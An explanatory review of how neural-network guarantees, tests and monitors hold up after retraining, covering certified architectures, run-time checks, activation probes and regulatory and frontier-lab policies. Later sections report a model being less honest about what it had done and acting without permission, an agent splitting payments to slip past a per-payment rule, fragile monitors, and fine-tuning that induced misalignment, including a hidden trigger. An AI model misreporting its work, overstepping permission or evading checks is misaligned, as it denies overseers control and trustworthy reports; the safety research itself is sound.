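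ReLU networks with non-negative weights are convex, so their output can rise ever more steeply but can't rise and then level off. Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, remove this limit by alternating ReLU with its mirror image, min(z, 0). For example, ReLU(1 + min(z, 0)) is 0 up to z = −1, rises to 1 at z = 0 and stays there. They prove that four such layers can approximate any monotone function. They also propose a layer that accepts weights of either sign, applying positive weights to ReLU(x) and negative weights to ReLU(−x). ReLU(−x) never rises as x rises, and a negative weight reverses its direction, so the layer is monotone for all weights.

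They tested the design on five datasets, in which only some of the inputs had to be monotone. It matched or beat every method it was compared with, eight on three of the datasets and six on the other two. On heart disease, its accuracy was 94 per cent, compared with 75 to 90 per cent for the others. On loan defaults, it tied for first at 65.4 per cent. All the methods in the comparison enforce monotonicity, so the results don't measure how much the restriction reduces accuracy. If the true relationship isn't monotone, retraining can't remove the resulting error, because the architecture can't represent that relationship.

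### Layers with a fixed Lipschitz bound

A network has Lipschitz bound L if moving the input by a distance d never moves its list of output scores by more than L × d. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain how such a bound certifies a classifier's answer. The label cannot change within a distance of

(top score − second score) / (√2 × L).

The √2 appears because the gap closes fastest when the top score falls and its rival rises by the same amount. If both move by t, the gap shrinks by 2t while the list of scores moves by only √2 × t.

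Every ordinary ReLU network has some Lipschitz bound L, but retraining changes it, and multiplying the layers' norms usually gives a value too large to be useful. Building each layer so that it can never increase a distance fixes L at 1. The layer stores a square matrix θ, which training can change freely, but multiplies its input by exp(θ − θᵀ), where exp is the matrix exponential and θᵀ is θ with its rows and columns exchanged. The matrix exp(θ − θᵀ) is always orthogonal, so it preserves distances. In the 2 by 2 case it is a rotation, and training can change only the angle. ReLU never increases a distance either, so the whole network has L = 1 for every θ.

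The formula and the bound still hold after retraining, but the gap between the scores must be recomputed for each input. A gap of 0.7 gives a radius of 0.49, and if retraining cuts the gap to 0.2, the radius falls to 0.14. Computing the new radius takes one ordinary evaluation of the network. Brau and colleagues stress that a certificate establishes that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. If retraining changes the label of a photograph from "cat" to "dog", the new certificate guarantees that the label stays "dog" for any change to the photograph smaller than the new radius.

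Some methods of limiting L do not survive every kind of retraining. Methods that only add a penalty during training keep the matrices close to orthogonal without guaranteeing it. Others use a special optimizer that moves from one orthogonal matrix to another, and later fine-tuning with an ordinary optimizer will generally break the bound. Brau and colleagues also warn that a common way of estimating a matrix's norm approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early underestimates L and overstates the certified radius.

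In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) used the special-optimizer approach to train networks with up to two billion weights on ImageNet. The largest network classified 57.0 per cent of test images correctly, with 41.2 per cent certified as both correct and stable within a radius of 36/255. This tiny radius is equivalent to changing one colour value of one pixel by 36 of its 255 levels, or every value in a 224-by-224 image by about a tenth of a level. A second network, trained for a radius of 1, reached 41.0 per cent accuracy and 22.4 per cent certified accuracy.

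By comparison, the unrestricted ImageNet classifier used in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) is 88.6 per cent accurate. Its design and training also differ, so the restriction may not account for the whole difference, but it clearly reduces accuracy a lot. More weights and data help a little. Doubling LipNeXt from one to two billion weights raised certified accuracy by about one percentage point, and Brau and colleagues cite a finding that doubling the training data for CIFAR-10 adds about 5 per cent.

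The approach also excludes the standard transformer. Its attention layers multiply one function of the input by another, so no fixed L limits how fast their output can change. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. LipNeXt replaces attention with a fixed operation that shifts values between neighbouring positions.

### Randomized smoothing

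Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee for any classifier, including a transformer, by changing how the system uses it. The system adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. If the noise has standard deviation σ, and the two most common labels have probabilities p and q, the system's answer cannot change within a distance of

(σ/2) × (Ψ⁻¹(p) − Ψ⁻¹(q)),

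where Ψ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding point on the standard normal curve.

The proof uses the fact that two nearby inputs produce heavily overlapping clouds of noisy copies, so the probability of a label can't differ much between them, however erratic the classifier is. Brau and colleagues state this as a Lipschitz bound, under which Ψ⁻¹ of a label's probability changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. The gap between two labels' Ψ⁻¹ values therefore changes by at most 2/σ per unit, and dividing the gap at the original input by this rate gives the radius. The theorem holds for any weights, although the weights affect p and q.

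After retraining, the system must estimate p and q again for each input. With σ = 0.5, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a radius of 0.64, and probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 give 0.26. The estimates come from random samples, so each certificate has a small chance of being wrong. If 1,000 noisy copies of an input all receive the same label, then p is at least 0.993 with 99.9 per cent confidence, which gives a radius of 1.23. This is the largest radius that 1,000 copies can certify at that confidence, and 100,000 copies raise it only to about 1.9.

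The theorem also holds for classifiers that perform poorly on noisy images, but their certificates are of little use. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports that certified accuracy drops sharply when a classifier is trained without noisy images, so an engineer who fine-tunes a smoothed classifier only on clean images could lose most of its certificates. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* describes another approach, in which a separate model removes the noise before the image goes to an off-the-shelf classifier. On 250 ImageNet images, with σ between 1 and 2, replacing one vote with five raised certified accuracy but lowered accuracy on clean images.

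Sharper theorems can make the guarantee depend on the weights again. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) derives a new radius that uses the base classifier's Lipschitz bound. An engineer who relied on this radius would have to establish the bound again after retraining.

### Run-time checks with a verified fallback

A controller can safely use an untrusted network if a trusted component checks each action before it takes effect. The Simplex architecture combines a high-performance controller that has no guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first used it to test new controllers and to update controllers on running systems, so it suits retraining well. *GURU* (2026) applies the same pattern to learned agents, with validated programs such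 as a detect-and-avoid algorithm as the safe controllers.

A check of this kind could enforce property 3, which Pham and Sun could no longer prove for some of the aircraft networks after ordinary retraining. Whenever the other aircraft was in the property's region, the system would discard the advisory "clear of conflict" and choose the best of the other four. Property 3 would then hold for all weights. A badly retrained network could still advise a turn in the wrong direction, since property 3 doesn't forbid that.

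Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove a general limit on the risk. At each step, the check computes a set of permitted actions. If the network proposes an action in this set, the system carries it out, and otherwise the fallback takes over. Over T steps,

chance of a violation ≤ Γ + (ε₁ + … + ε_T) + η.

Γ is the chance that the system's true state is ever outside the range of states the check allows for. Each ε is the chance that the check permits an action it should have excluded for one of those states. η is the remaining risk in the fallback and its proof. If none of these errors occurs, every action is either a safe proposal or the verified fallback, so a violation requires at least one of them. If the check has no randomness, the ε terms can be zero, and with Γ = 0.001 and η = 0.0005, the limit on the chance of a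 violation would be 0.0015 for every possible network.

The fallback's proof and the limit hold after retraining because neither depends on the network. Engineers still need to remeasure how often the fallback takes over, since a worse network will trigger it more often. The proof requires that the network cannot bypass or relax the check. A rule that skipped the check whenever the network's confidence was high would void the guarantee.

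Wan and colleagues also prove that poor sensors limit any such check. Suppose an action is safe in one state and unsafe in another, and let δ, between 0 and 1, measure how well the observations distinguish the two states. The chance of permitting the action in the unsafe state, plus the chance of refusing it in the safe state, plus δ, must be at least 1. If the observations barely distinguish the states, with δ at 0.1, and the chance of permitting the action in the unsafe state is at most 0.01, the check must refuse it in the safe state at least 89 per cent of the time. Retraining the network doesn't help, because the sensors don't supply the missing information. Wan and colleagues report no experiments.

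### Monitors that read hidden activations

Many monitors for language models read the model's hidden activations instead of its outputs. A common type, the linear probe, takes a fixed weighted sum of the activations to detect, for example, a harmful request. Its weights come from training on one version of the model, so the probe can become inaccurate when the model changes. Freezing the layers below a monitor prevents this, as in Cheng and Yan's model car, but most language-model updates change those layers.

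Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two language models with two and seven billion weights, updated the models and tested the unchanged probes. Duan measured the chance that a probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. This chance fell by at least 0.05 in 43 to 54 per cent of the tests after fine-tuning, depending on the method, and in at most 3.3 per cent after quantization. Probes for personal information were the most fragile, with drops this large in 57 per cent of all their tests, compared with 8 per cent for probes that distinguish unsafe requests from harmless ones that look similar.

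The information was usually still present but in a different form. In a sample of 42 cases, new probes trained on the updated model recovered a median of 98 per cent of the lost performance. Duan also found a less demanding repair, which runs the same prompts through both versions and fits a map from the new activations to the old ones, so that the old probe can read them. In a separate test, this repaired all 111 stale cases, although regaining half of the lost performance was enough to count as repaired. The method needs a copy of the old model, and even up-to-date probes provide only statistical evidence.

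A run-time check that uses a probe to decide which actions to permit has the same problem. The limit proved by Wan and colleagues requires a check that is sound for every possible network, but a probe's error rate is known only for the version of the network on which it was measured.

### Verifying outputs instead of weights

Some researchers propose leaving an AI system's weights unverified and checking everything it does. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) would require an agent to attach a short cryptographic proof to its actions, showing that they satisfy an agreed rule, such as that a payment stays under a limit and goes to an approved supplier. Engineers would write policies and legal requirements as logical conditions, and software would translate them into equations for the proof system. The proposal doesn't restrict how the agent works, so the rule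 and its checker would stay the same after retraining, but every new action would need its own proof.

Wan and colleagues criticize a weaker form of output checking, in which a statistical test or a learned critic judges one proposed action at a time. Suppose every available action is unsafe and the test wrongly accepts each with a probability of 5 per cent. If the errors are independent, the test will accept at least one unsafe action 40 per cent of the time when the network proposes 10, and 92 per cent of the time when it proposes 50. The chance is lower if the errors tend to coincide, and for 10 proposals it can reach 50 per cent if they never do. A retrained network may make more proposals or more varied ones, so an error rate measured with the old network can't be relied on for the new one. Wan and colleagues propose instead to limit the chance that the set of permitted actions contains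 any unsafe action, so that the number of proposals doesn't matter.

Cryptographic proofs also avoid this problem, because an agent has practically no chance of producing a valid proof for an action that breaks the rule. But an agent can exploit a gap in the rule through repeated attempts. If the rule limits each payment to 1,000 dollars, an agent can send 10,000 dollars in ten payments, each with a valid proof. A limit on the running total would prevent this, but whoever writes the rules has to anticipate the need for it.

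### Requirements that are hard to write down

All of these methods need a written requirement, which can refer only to what is available where the guarantee applies, such as the network's inputs and outputs or a measured distance to another car. The theorem by Wan and colleagues takes the set of safe actions as given. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that existing run-time filters mainly check for local dangers such as collisions and road-boundary violations. A car that never moves would pass most of these checks. The framework applies a broader requirement by checking whether each high-level command still lets the car reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget.

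Some requirements cannot be guaranteed independently of the weights. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) deals with agents that propose changes to cloud systems. A proposed change can be valid in form and still be a mistake. The paper's gate can strictly enforce the approval procedure, but the judgement of whether a change is sensible remains probabilistic and depends on calibration. If engineers calibrated that judgement on one agent's proposals, they would have to test it again after retraining the agent.

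*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats run-time enforcement as a complement to testing and verification. Its design takes the safety constraints from verification and the monitor's thresholds from testing. Constraints on the system's physical behaviour can stay the same when the network changes, but thresholds based on the old network's failures need checking against the new network.

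## Assurance for systems that are updated often

Regulators and AI companies have set rules for what evidence a retrained system needs before it returns to use. The rules described here rely mostly on tests, and none requires a formal proof. They differ in which changes call for new evidence and who reviews it.

### Medical devices

In the United States, a company must normally apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it makes a change that could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of a medical device. Retraining the neural network inside a device can be such a change. Since December 2022, the law has let the FDA authorize planned changes in advance, when it reviews the device itself. The company sets them out in a predetermined change control plan. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what a plan should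 contain, and the August 2025 edition of the guidance keeps the same three parts:

- a description of each planned change and the performance expected afterwards
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing the update, with pass marks fixed in advance
- an assessment of the benefits and risks

For example, the maker of a program that looks for tumours in scans might plan to retrain it on new scans from similar patients, or to extend it to another manufacturer's scanner or a group of patients for whom the maker previously had too little data. The FDA considers changes like these potentially suitable if the device keeps its intended use. It recommends that a plan contain only a few specific changes, each of which the company can test.

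If an update follows the plan, the company needs no new application. It runs the tests in the protocol, keeps the results in its own records and releases the update. The FDA doesn't intend to review such updates again, although it expects a summary of them if the company later applies for some other change. An update that misses a pass mark deviates from the plan. Selling a device that deviates from its plan is generally illegal, and the FDA can seek an injunction or seize the devices.

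The test data must be independent of the training data and should generally come from several sites. How the pass mark is defined also matters when updates are frequent. Suppose a plan requires the program to find at least 90 per cent of the tumours in a fresh set of 500 scans, each showing one tumour, and an update's true detection rate is only 89 per cent. The update will still pass about 26 per cent of the time. If the company tries ten updates of this quality, each on a fresh set, the chance that at least one passes is 95 per cent.

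A stricter plan could require 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is at least 90 per cent. To pass, an update would have to find at least 462 of the 500 tumours. An update with a true rate of 89 per cent would pass less than 1 per cent of the time, and ten such attempts would produce at least one pass about 7 per cent of the time.

The rules also keep unreviewed updates from lowering the standard for later devices. Under one common procedure, the FDA clears a new device by comparing it with an older one. If the older device has a change plan, the comparison must use the version the FDA authorized, before any changes made under the plan.

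Some devices retrain themselves automatically. The FDA will consider plans for these too, and suggests that companies limit the range of automatic updates. A safe weight region would be one way to do this, but the FDA doesn't ask for one.

### Aircraft and the EU AI Act

European aviation guidance is more restrictive. *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024), from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), covers systems that assist or work alongside people. It applies to models that engineers train and freeze before approval, and excludes models that keep learning in service. An aircraft maker can still retrain a model on the ground, but must treat the new version as a change to an approved design.

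EASA also comes closer than the FDA to asking for proofs. Its guidance lists formal methods as one way to show that a trained model behaves stably, though applicants may use other evidence instead. In 2023 the agency and Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment maker, published a study of such methods on a network that estimates how much longer a component will last.

The EU AI Act, like the FDA's rules, separates planned changes from unplanned ones. Under the text adopted in 2024, the provider of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, has to assess whether the system complies with the Act and repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". A change is substantial if the provider didn't plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Changes to a system that keeps learning in use don't count if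 the provider determined and documented them in advance. The Act calls for statistical tests, using metrics and probabilistic thresholds chosen beforehand.

Separate rules cover general-purpose models, including the large language models behind chatbots. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission suggests that a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Fine-tuning usually uses far less.

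The original developer has continuing duties for its most capable models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how its practices fit the Act's code of practice and a Californian law on frontier AI. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI commits to reconsidering its safety reports on these models at least every six months. It must also revise a report if further training changes what the model can do. Because this rule depends on an update's effect, even a small training run can trigger it, but somebody must first notice the effect.

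### Rules that frontier developers set for themselves

Developers of the most capable models also have their own policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that these typically call for evaluations during training, before deployment and after deployment. The evaluations mainly test for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks.

OpenAI's first policy, a 2023 draft, called for new evaluations at least every time the effective computing power used in training doubled. Its later *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds. If a model reaches "High", OpenAI doesn't deploy it until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches "Critical", the safeguards must already be in place during development. In August 2026, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that the company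 was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or crossing these thresholds.

OpenAI has since proposed a broader requirement based on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that the idea comes from safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, and counted fine-tuning as development.

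OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which the company calls an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

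Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026) describes OpenAI's procedure for reviewing and pausing training runs. After the safety case for a run is written, another member of the team looks for weaknesses in it and writes a dissent, which the people running the training have to answer. The case then goes to senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. If nobody responds in time to a high-priority alert during training, the run pauses automatically. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the safety case, OpenAI has to start a prepared plan for pausing every affected run.

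A safety case can lapse even if the weights stay the same, because it also depends on the sandbox, the monitoring and current knowledge of attacks. A theorem about fixed weights doesn't lapse in this way, but it establishes much less about the whole system.

The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and exclude deployment inside or outside the company, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) fills part of this gap. It describes three stages (research, use by employees and release to the public) and requires a safety review before a model moves from one to the next. The company says that its new requirements slow the release of models.

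OpenAI set these rules itself and can change them. The reviews also produce a judgement about evidence, and they have no verifier to automatically reject a flawed argument.

### How far verifiers scale

No current verifier could prove that a large language model behaves well in general, even if a regulator asked for such a proof. One of the largest networks in the 2025 competition's benchmarks is VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights, compared with about 13,000 in an ACAS Xu network. The properties for VGG-16 concern very small changes to individual images. Most of the other networks are much smaller, and the transformers among them are small image classifiers.

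A language model with seven billion weights, which is small by current standards, is about 50 times the size of VGG-16 and 500,000 times the size of an ACAS Xu network.

Special architectures allow proofs about larger networks, such as the two-billion-weight LipNeXt classifiers, but these proofs show only that an answer is stable under tiny changes to an image. The competition's language benchmark covers only a small classifier that receives sentences as fixed lists of numbers, not the larger model that produces those numbers.

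A faster verifier wouldn't solve the whole problem, because some properties, such as deception, have no accepted mathematical definition that covers every possible conversation. Developers therefore assure language models mainly by testing samples of their behaviour.

### When test results stop applying

A test result is also evidence about only one set of weights. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear demonstration. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied insecure code without saying so. The examples contained nothing about ethics or politics. The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it wished for or what it would do as ruler of the world.

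On eight selected questions, the model fine-tuned on insecure code gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none. Fine-tuning on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. The insecure code alone therefore doesn't explain the result. The intentions that the examples implied the assistant had also seem to have mattered.

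A short test could have found the problem. If 20 per cent of answers to these questions are misaligned, a sample of 20 answers will include at least one misaligned answer about 99 per cent of the time. But a company that had fine-tuned a model to write code might have retested only its coding. Repeating the usual safety tests might also have missed the problem, because the model still usually refused harmful requests.

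Betley and colleagues also trained a version that wrote insecure code only when the prompt contained a particular trigger. It was broadly misaligned only when the trigger was present, so a tester who didn't know the trigger would probably have missed the change. If such a model misbehaved once in 1,000 answers without the trigger, a tester would need about 3,000 answers for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it misbehave at least once.

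Later experiments produced the effect with less training and in smaller models. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports. Some of the models gave misaligned answers up to 40 per cent of the time, and the effect appeared in models with only half a billion weights. A rank-1 LoRA update to a single layer was enough to change a model's answers on many subjects.

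The damage can be easy to undo. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI largely restored a model's alignment by fine-tuning it on a few hundred harmless examples. They also found internal features linked to the misaligned behaviour, including one associated with toxic characters, and they found emergent misalignment after reinforcement learning too. A developer that knows about the problem can repair the model with fine-tuning, but would still have to test the repaired version.

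Fine-tuning on 6,000 short examples takes a tiny fraction of the computation used to train GPT-4o. It would fall far below the Commission's one-third threshold and would not count as a doubling under OpenAI's 2023 draft. Rules based on computing power can identify updates likely to add major capabilities, but these results suggest they are a poor guide to whether earlier tests still apply.

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to a Wall Street Journal interview quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026), the model did worse on alignment tests than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. It was less honest with users about what it had done, and it sometimes went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI found the decline because it tested the new model instead of relying on the old one's results.

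The other case shows that repeating old tests may not be enough. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained to work on long tasks. The model failed in new ways that the pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI suspended access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring of the model's whole sequence of actions, then restored limited access. A model that works for longer has more opportunities to do something unwanted, so tests made of short tasks can miss failures that matter in use.

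### A re-verification budget

Where a proof is possible, the time it takes limits how often a company can update. Suppose a company retrains a controller every day and needs 40 hours to verify all its properties. Verification then falls another 16 hours behind each day. If reusing the old proof makes verification 2.4 times as fast, it takes about 17 hours, and the company can verify each version before the next one arrives.

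To allow daily updates, the 40-hour verification must run at least 40/24, or about 1.7, times faster. IVAN reached a speedup of 2.4 on some networks with rounded weights, but it was slower than verifying from scratch on others whose weights had changed by 10 per cent. The company therefore can't plan its schedule around the average speedup alone. If an unusually large update cut the speedup to 1.5, verification would take almost 27 hours and the company would miss a daily update.

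More computers let the company verify more versions, but they don't always shorten the wait for each one. With two identical sets of machines working on alternate versions, each set has 48 hours for a 40-hour job. The company can then verify every daily version even without reusing proofs, but each one enters service at least 40 hours after training. Dividing the properties among many machines would cut this delay, but if one property takes 20 of the 40 hours, the whole job still takes at least 20 hours unless the machines can also share the search for that property.

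The time budget also needs to allow for failures. If the verifier finds a counterexample near the end of a 17-hour run, a repair and a second full run take the total past 33 hours, and the previous version has to stay in service for another day. If one version in five fails, the company can release new versions on only about 80% of days.

Human review has a similar problem over a longer period. In November 2026, OpenAI gave four outside organizations access to its models during training and internal use. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), reports that one of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. GPT-6.1 Astra had been due about a month after GPT-6 Astra. At that pace, the model would be replaced several times during a four-month assessment.

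Part of such an assessment may still apply to later versions. For example, Apollo will examine the claim that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' safeguards. Evidence for this claim remains useful if the training process stays the same. Apollo will also examine the claim that strong tests do not bring out subversion, and those tests would need repeating on each new model.

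### What a developer can do

The simplest way to fit the budget is to update less often. The hypothetical company could verify a new version every two days with one set of machines and no speedup. Mowshowitz argues that frontier developers should release models more slowly, and suggested that Anthropic hold back its next top models until the end of 2026 unless a competitor caught up. OpenAI likewise says it is pacing its development and releases, and has paused some training.

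Verifying each update before release keeps known faults in service longer. Patients might wait for a more accurate version of a medical device, and a system under attack could be left with an open security hole. A company might therefore keep an older verified version to fall back on, or use a simple rule to block the dangerous behaviour while verification runs.

Re-verifying every release keeps the evidence current. Ugare and colleagues built IVAN to reduce the computation this takes for networks that verifiers can handle. For larger models, developers have to repeat tests instead, and OpenAI's stage reviews are one version of this. OpenAI also required an alignment evaluation of Astra before broader internal use.

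This option takes computing power and staff time and causes delays, partly because developers must make the tests themselves safe. A capable model can do damage during evaluation. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that tighter security for training and evaluation caused significant costs and delays to OpenAI's research. Some work remained on hold until the company could move it to more secure systems.

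A developer can avoid a full check after each update by keeping the model's weights within a region proved safe in advance. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues argue for this approach because complete re-validation is often impractical. It can cost too much, take too long or require data that the developer no longer has. They also suggest that a developer could enforce terms of use by letting customers fine-tune a model only within the safe region.

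This approach makes updates less flexible, and its guarantee covers only the requirement the developer wrote down. For example, a region that preserves accuracy on medical questions would give no guarantee against the broad misbehaviour that Betley and colleagues found. The developer would need a separate requirement for that, with representative examples.

The remaining option is to use checks outside the model. Wan and colleagues argue for run-time checks whose guarantees hold for any network. OpenAI uses less formal monitoring, in which classifiers read a model's internal activations at every token it generates and pass suspicious activity to automated investigators. Help Net Security reports that this adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing power used to run the monitored models.

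Monitoring also takes time. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of spotting a concern. If the alert is for a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The activity could therefore continue for up to an hour after the concern is spotted. That may be soon enough to contain a slow failure, but a collision-avoidance system has to block a dangerous action before it happens.

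Monitoring also does not remove the need for new tests after an update. OpenAI's classifiers read a model's activations. Duan found that probes, which also read activations, were often less accurate after fine-tuning, so the classifiers need testing on each new version of the model.
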